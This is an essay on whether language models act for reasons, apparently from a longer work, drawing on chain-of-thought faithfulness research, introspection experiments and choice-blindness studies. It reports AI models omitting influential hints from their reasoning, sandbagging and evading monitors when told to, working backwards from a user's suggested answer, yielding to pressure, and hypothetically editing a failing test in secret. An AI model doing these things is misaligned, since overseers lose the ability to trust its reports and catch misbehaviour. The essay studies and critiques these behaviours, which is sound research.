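Butterfill would probably not be satisfied. He describes Ashwin, who buys lilies to cheer up Sarah. Ashwin's reason might be that she likes lilies, or just that she appreciates being given flowers. Some philosophers say that his reason depends on which of these beliefs he acts on. Others, including Millikan, say that it depends on which fact explains why such gifts worked in the past. Butterfill thinks that both are right, but about different kinds of action. Rats and dogs do what is in fact reasonable without being aware of reasons as reasons, whereas people sometimes act partly because they find an action reasonable.

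Butterfill illustrates the difference with Ayesha, who kisses Tom to console him and is surprised to find herself doing it. She knows her purpose but not why a kiss should serve it. When she works that out and carries on, she is acting for a reason in his sense. The robot already has what Ayesha lacks at first, because its model represents how the corridor leads to the lift. But it doesn't consider whether its prediction is a good basis for turning. A robot that noticed its map was a month old and sent for a new one before relying on it would be closer to what Butterfill has in mind.

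*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency by the ability to model what would happen if one acted in various ways, and allows that artificial systems may have it. Predicting what will happen next isn't enough. Rafiee and Sutton describe a system, from the work of Goddu and colleagues, that has learned the sequence of traffic lights. It may predict green, yellow and red perfectly, but if the light breaks and somebody has to stop the traffic, it has no way to work out what to do.

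*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* argues that Brandom's theory suits language models because it explains meaning by the inferences that connect sentences and the norms of those who use them, not by a speaker's mental states, and so can stay neutral on whether models have intentions. The paper adds a theory of truth as consensus and treats human feedback as a source of norms. This may explain how a model's sentences have meaning, but it leaves out Brandom's requirement that a speaker answer for what she says. A model is right to output "polygonal" after "rectangular", but whether it has kept a commitment depends on what it would do, and what others could demand of it, if it had output "round" instead.

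### Correction and memory

Paul Horwich, who explains meaning by regular use, considered requiring that a rule-follower be able to correct itself by acting against its first inclination, though he doubted that this was strictly necessary. Janović and Babič think that language models barely meet this requirement, because they revise an answer only when someone prompts them to. That is true of a chatbot that answers immediately, but a reasoning model can correct itself unprompted in its chain of thought, and a coding agent changes its program after a failed test.

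Accepting only good corrections is harder. If a model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, then gives in when a user insists on Sydney, it is responding to the user and not to the standard. Researchers could test for this by objecting, with equal confidence, to 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. A model that changed 90 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones would be using objections as evidence, while one that changed 90 of the wrong answers and 85 of the right ones would mostly be yielding to pressure. People yield to pressure too, so the difference between them and models is one of degree. How long a correction lasts depends on how current systems are designed. A model with fixed weights and no memory between conversations will need the same correction again tomorrow, but one that saves notes from its conversations may not.

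Keeping a commitment also depends on memory. If a shop's chatbot promises a refund on Monday and denies in a new conversation on Tuesday that refunds are possible, it may have no record of its promise. Without a record of a claim, it also can't withdraw the claim, which the theory that Cappelen and Dever describe would require it to do. Developers can supply the record, and a model that relies on this outside record can still keep a commitment, just as a man with Alzheimer's disease can carry out his plan to visit a museum by looking up the address in his notebook.

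A record becomes a commitment only if the agent uses it as the shopper uses his list. Michael Bratman, who studies how people carry out long plans, adds that an intention shouldn't be reconsidered every time a new option turns up. An agent that drops a day's work whenever a web page suggests something else hardly has an intention, even though it has a memory. An agent that never reconsiders, like the robot that always turns left, isn't much better. Agents may fall anywhere between these extremes, as people do, so steadiness is again a matter of degree.

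It is also unclear whose commitment it would be. Developers run many copies of a model at once, and one copy may make a promise that never appears in another's input. Companies face the same problem with their employees, and solve it with shared records and rules about who may promise what. Developers could do the same for copies of a model, so this difference too depends on how people currently set them up.

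### Stakes and standing

Having something at stake is the best candidate for a difference in kind. When a language model fails a task, nothing obviously bad happens to it. A developer could make a robot that has to find its own electricity, or an agent that has to earn the money for its computing, and failure might then end its activity. But an enactivist can answer that a battery level is just another target an engineer chose. Unlike a bacterium, the robot doesn't make its own parts. If having standards of one's own requires this kind of self-production, language models lack them, and adding memory or giving them longer tasks won't change that.

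The difference is real, but the examples of the mathematician and the soldier make it doubtful that every standard depends on it. We could also use a weaker notion of stakes, where an agent has something at stake if failure would set back a goal it keeps across tasks. An agent that loses a program it has worked on for a week has suffered such a setback, and if it has memory, it may change how it works as a result. The agent's ability to plan doesn't settle whether the setback is bad *for* the agent, as injury is for an animal.

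Fenoglio also says that people and models differ in kind, but he bases the difference on a speaker's position in a community, where others can challenge her, sanction her and withdraw her entitlements. He concludes that no behaviour could show that a model has such a position, but he leaves open whether future institutions could give it one. If they could, the difference depends on current institutions and not on the nature of machines. The law already lets companies make promises and can require them to pay damages, although a company has no body or feelings.

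Behaviour is also more relevant to standing than Fenoglio allows. Parents begin to hold a child to her promises as she becomes able to keep them, and they would be foolish to begin earlier. A sanction also has to make a difference to the one sanctioned. Fining a model would be pointless if it had no use for money and no memory of the fine. Retraining changes how a model behaves, but the model needn't understand why, so retraining may be closer to repair than to punishment.

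Some models already develop conventions by interacting with one another. Fenoglio says that these are only stable patterns until people take them up as norms. It is hard to see why only people could do this. He relies on Kripke's argument that no fact about an isolated system determines the correct way to go on, but a group of models that corrected one another wouldn't be isolated. Beyond agreeing, the members of such a group would have to treat some outputs as mistakes, even outputs that most of them had produced.

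### Rejecting the standard

A person can decide that a standard is wrong. A student may tell her examiner that the answer key has an error, and a chess player may give up chess. Fenoglio makes a related point about systems designed to plan with a model of the world. Such a system may leave out details that don't matter for its task, but engineers have fixed the task, and therefore what matters, and nothing in the system can contest their choice.

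A chatbot that refuses to write a fraudulent email rejects what its user wants, but it may only be applying a standard that its developer gave it. That can't disqualify it from holding itself to a standard, because people also get most of their standards from parents and teachers. Nor do people reject all their standards at once. The student criticises the answer key by appealing to the subject, and someone who decides that her teachers were wrong about the subject appeals to something else she has learned. Nobody rejects a standard the way Enoch's shmagent does, by standing outside every standard of agency and asking for a reason to accept one.

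Unlike most present models, people can make lasting changes to themselves after criticising a standard they were taught. A woman who rejects her parents' views on honesty may spend years changing her habits. A model with frozen weights can criticise its training well, but doing so does not change its weights. Notes that it carries from one task to the next could change its behaviour a little, and developers could let its criticisms influence its later training, so this difference is also a feature of present design. The ability to criticise one standard by another comes in degrees.

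Rejecting a test as wrong is different from cheating on it. Suppose a coding agent finds that one of its tests requires 7 × 8 to be 54. If it makes the program output 54, it has accepted the test as its standard. If it secretly changes the test, it has only avoided failing. If it keeps 56, reports the fault and accepts the lower score, it is treating arithmetic as the standard and the test as a fallible way to check whether the program meets it. Its developers may have trained it to report such faults, but a good teacher would have taught a student to do the same.

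## Whether a model's stated reasons explain its outputs

A coding agent that refuses to make its program output 54 for 7 × 8 may write that the test is wrong. That consideration may have led to the refusal, or the refusal may have had some other cause and the agent may have written the kind of thing people write when they refuse. The sentence is evidence of a motivating reason only if it is suitably connected to what the agent did.

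Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports the factors that influenced the answer, whether or not the answer is right. Someone who guesses wrong and admits that he guessed has explained his answer faithfully. An explanation can be unfaithful even when the answer is right and every statement in the explanation about the subject is true.

### Planting a hint

An experimenter can test a stated reason by changing one factor and checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions that factor. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method for chains of thought in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, or worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

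In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had influenced a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. After reinforcement learning, models exploited hints more often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

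Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. On a question about boiling points, for example, a model might choose B at first, then D after reading that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If its chain of thought discusses only boiling points and never mentions the professor, that reasoning counts as unfaithful under this test.

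In 10,276 runs, models switched to the answer suggested by a hint in the text. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these runs. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often. A second method, which first searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

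| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

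The professor's opinion is near the bottom of one column and at the top of the other. The phrase search counted any mention of what the professor believes, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A chain of thought that contains a mention of the professor's view, a promise to work independently and then an argument for the professor's answer would pass the first check and probably fail the second. The second check is closer to a test for a motivating reason, because a consideration can be mentioned without being given as one's reason.

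The low rate for the model's supposed earlier answer may be partly an artifact. That hint changed only about 11% of answers, compared with 54% for the stolen key. Adding almost any sentence to a prompt can occasionally change an answer, and some of those changes will match the suggested option by chance. These chance matches would make up a larger share of the 11% than of the 54%, and an explanation that doesn't mention the hint would not be omitting a reason for them. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead of the hint would help show how common they are.

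The rate at which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges hints that influenced its answers varies between tests. It was 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the rate was higher because his hints were more explicit and his judge counted more as an acknowledgement, and possibly because the model had changed.

A user who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who also sees the chain of thought. Words connected with the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress their acknowledgement of the hint, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question would leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

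### Leaving out a cause

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A network's computation is spread over many parts that work at once, so no short text could report all of it. When they repeated the hint test on three small models, at least 80% of the chains failed. They then applied other tests to the failed chains.

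One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. Another trains the model to unlearn a single reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes. By the second test, at least half of the chains that Zaman and Srivastava could check from one model, Llama-3.2-3B, contained a step that mattered to the answer, although none of these chains mentioned the hint.

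They also had the models answer each question many times. For a small Google model given the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains would mention it was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the omissions were mostly a matter of compression. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that mentioned the hint in 13% of its chains, independently each time, would score 89%, and a reader usually sees only one chain. For hints in metadata, or black squares beside the suggested answer, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

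Still, they are right that a chain of thought can help cause an answer without mentioning everything that caused the chain. The professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for D, and those arguments might then lead it to answer D. Similarly, a man who badly wants to leave his job finds many merits in the first offer he gets and accepts it because of them. He gives his reasons accurately, but a friend deciding whether to trust his judgement also needs to know how badly he wanted to leave.

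Planted hints are also unusual, so it is hard to tell from them how often ordinary explanations mislead. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for misleading explanations on standard tests without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. If it answers "yes" both when asked whether the first of two rivers is longer and when asked whether the second is, at least one of its arguments probably justifies an answer that something else determined. Reasoning models did better than others on these tests, but their explanations still weren't entirely faithful.

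### What a monitor can read

Developers can use a model's chain of thought to catch misbehaviour without a complete account of its causes, but the chain must contain enough information for a monitor, usually another model, to detect what the model is doing. Researchers call this property monitorability. A chain that included only true causes would still have low monitorability if it left out the important one, such as a plan to read the answer key.

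OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model card more bluntly describes "a substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

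These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and says it found no sign of hidden reasoning encoded in innocent-looking text. Still, the results make a clean chain of thought weaker evidence of what caused an output. The concern with the models that ignored the professor was that their working might omit a cause by accident, whereas Astra can leave out incriminating details when told to.

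### Carrying the one

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with its actual computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The network uses two pathways rather than adding column by column. One estimates the rough size of the sum, at around 92, and the other computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

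Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such guidance. Training a model to predict people's explanations does not reward it for describing its own method, so there is no reason why its explanations should match how it does sums.

But the example doesn't show that the model gave a false *reason*. Someone who greets an old friend can't say how he recognised her face, and any account he gives may be wrong, but his reason for greeting her is still that she is his friend. Similarly, "because 36 plus 59 is 95" could be a good reason for the answer even if the model misdescribes how it did the sum.

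Another of Anthropic's examples counts more heavily against a model's stated reasons. The model had to compute the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily do, and multiply the result by 5. In one version, it claimed to have done the calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. In another, the user mentioned having got 4 as the answer, and the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. It gave the cosine as a reason for its final answer, although it had derived the cosine from the user's answer. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, so the researchers may have missed a calculation in the first version. The evidence for backwards reasoning is stronger, because when the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's working changed to match.

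### Injected words

An accurate report isn't enough for introspection. A model may correctly call itself a neural network because developers trained it to. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, also requires that the report depend on the internal state it describes, and that the model not infer the state from its own earlier output. The researchers tested for this dependence by changing the state.

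Researchers asked a model to talk about a word, such as "bread", recorded its activity just before the reply, and subtracted its average activity for other words. In a different conversation, they told the model that someone might inject a thought, then added the resulting pattern to its activity. Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and identified the word in about 20% of trials at the network layer and injection strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

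The model reported the injection before it had written anything about the word, so it couldn't have inferred it from its own text. Injecting words also didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. This is good evidence that some reports depend on internal states in the right way. But the model failed in about four out of five trials, and the researchers think it may have invented much of what it added, such as how the injected thought felt. When they asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

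Another of their experiments comes closer to asking the model for reasons. They made the model's answer "bread" in a conversation where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually called the word an accident. When they injected "bread" into its internal activity from before the answer, it was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it invented an explanation of why bread had come to mind. So the model's claim about its intention did depend on an earlier internal state, as it should, but its explanation for that intention was false, because the experimenters had put "bread" there.

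In some cases a model has no earlier choice to report. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which models had to choose secretly from ten numbered options. At that stage every run had the same transcript and so the same internal state, yet the models' later answers were spread over all ten options. A model therefore had not made a particular choice until it stated one. Afterwards, its preferences agreed with the stated choice about 99% of the time, and its explanations fitted that choice too. A sentence like "I chose 8 because I like even numbers" would then be about a choice that the model made by announcing it.

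When the experimenters wrote a choice into the context and labelled it secret, the models stuck to it, giving it about 99.9% of the probability. A reasoning model might likewise stick to a choice it had written in its chain of thought.

### Stockings and photographs

People invent reasons too. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an example in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but according to Wenbin Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of the shoppers mentioned position, and they instead cited differences in quality that didn't exist.

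The objection about incomplete explanations also applies here. If a shopper worked from left to right and the last pair looked smoothest to her, its apparent smoothness may have been her reason for choosing it. She was wrong about the stockings and didn't know why that pair looked smoothest, but she may have been right about what she acted on. The four-to-one preference is also a pattern across many people, which no single shopper could see.

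In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues got around this difficulty by asking people to choose between photographs of two faces, then secretly swapping the photographs and asking why they had chosen the one now in front of them. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they confidently gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, an effect called choice blindness. In later experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes, and some defended positions opposite to their own.

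Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people comparing answers from AI systems. In 200 trials, the page asking for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected, and they did not report 91% of the swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its accuracy.

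In later work, measurements of people's pupils suggest that some who report nothing have registered the swap without being aware of it, or at least without objecting. In Wu's experiment, 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness, and nine who had reported no swaps described the trick afterwards. Some of their explanations matched the answer they had originally chosen. Participants might also keep quiet because they think the experimenter wants them to, although Wu argues that this can't explain his results. Paid participants with four more comparisons to complete also have little reason to challenge a web page. People probably know their reasons for choices they care about, such as whom to marry, better than these experiments suggest.

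Wu also calmly told 15 language models that they had preferred the other answer. Nine went along with this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in between 4.1% and 33.0%. These rates look much better than the human result, but the models' earlier replies, with their reasoning, were still in the conversation, and people would also do well with a written record of their choice. When Wu had the models first give only their choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 went along in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%, though six models still detected nearly every false claim.

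Inaccurate reports therefore don't distinguish models from people. The percentages can't be ranked against each other, because noticing a swapped photograph is a different task from mentioning a professor. The errors do arise differently. A model can learn to explain its answers by predicting people's explanations, so it may describe carrying the 1 without ever having done it, whereas a person who describes that method has usually practised it. But the shoppers probably also drew on common ideas about what makes stockings good, and neither they nor the model found the cause by introspection.

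### Keeping to a stated reason

Giving a reason may commit the speaker to acting consistently with it, as well as report a cause. On this view, a stated reason should be judged by what the speaker does next. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience has to reject the next equally inexperienced applicant too, or explain the difference. Her explanation still commits her even if she actually rejected him because she disliked his accent.

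Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how well models' explanations predict their later answers. A model might read a description of a patient, decide whether he has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. The score is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

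If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 0.3. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases covering medicine, business and moral dilemmas. The scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanation also improved the predictions more than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model itself, not just good arguments for its answer.

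*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that human participants also predicted models' answers more accurately after reading the models' explanations, though the size of the benefit depended on how the experimenters had changed the questions.

But in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, so a preference for saving women fits its choices better than the principle it gave. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites other studies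 that also found substantial differences between what models say they value and what they choose.

If the principle bound GPT-5.2, swerving was a mistake by a standard the model itself had stated. But these experiments can't show whether the principle bound it, because the model was given the second dilemma without any record of its first answer. A manager who had forgotten the first applicant could contradict herself just as innocently. When models do keep to their reasons in such tests, they do so because the same weights produce both the explanation and the later answer, not because they remember the explanation. Mayne and colleagues also didn't give people the same task, so the rate of misleading explanations doesn't show that models are worse than people at keeping to their principles.

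Models often stick to what they have said when the record is available. In the secret-choice game, their later preferences nearly always followed the choice they had stated. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tended to keep its own answer, but that this tendency almost vanished when the experimenters attributed the answer to another model. The tendency resembles taking responsibility for a claim, but it also resembles stubbornness, and the researchers regard it as an irrational bias.

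In another part of Wu's study, the experimenter correctly told each model what it had preferred, then pushed it to change that preference. The typical model did so in 91.4% of trials. Many of these models had just corrected a false claim about their choice, so they could identify what they had said, but they did not treat it as something they had to defend or withdraw for a reason.

Developers can train models to be more consistent. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), the training rewards agreement between a model's general description of its behaviour, such as how it handles requests involving discrimination, and what it does when it gets such a request. A model that says it refuses these requests but complies with them could change its description, as Anscombe's detective corrects his list, which would make the description a more accurate report. Or it could start refusing, as the shopper swaps the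 margarine for butter, which would treat the description as a commitment. A score that measures only agreement would be the same in both cases.

Human consistency has the same ambiguity. After a swap, people's preferences between faces shifted towards the face they had been told they chose, and people whose political answers were secretly reversed changed how they intended to vote. They acted consistently with reasons that were never theirs, so it would be odd to praise them for keeping their word.

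To test commitment better, the researchers could show GPT-5.2 both of its answers to the dilemma and ask it to comment on them. It might attribute the difference to the sex of the victims and drop the principle. It might keep the principle and change its second answer. Or it might invent a difference between the cases to justify both answers, as people often do. The researchers could then give it a third dilemma, with four children in place of the women, and check whether its answer is consistent with that response. They would have to avoid hinting at which answer they preferred, because a model that gives way to pressure so easily might revise its answer only to match the hint.
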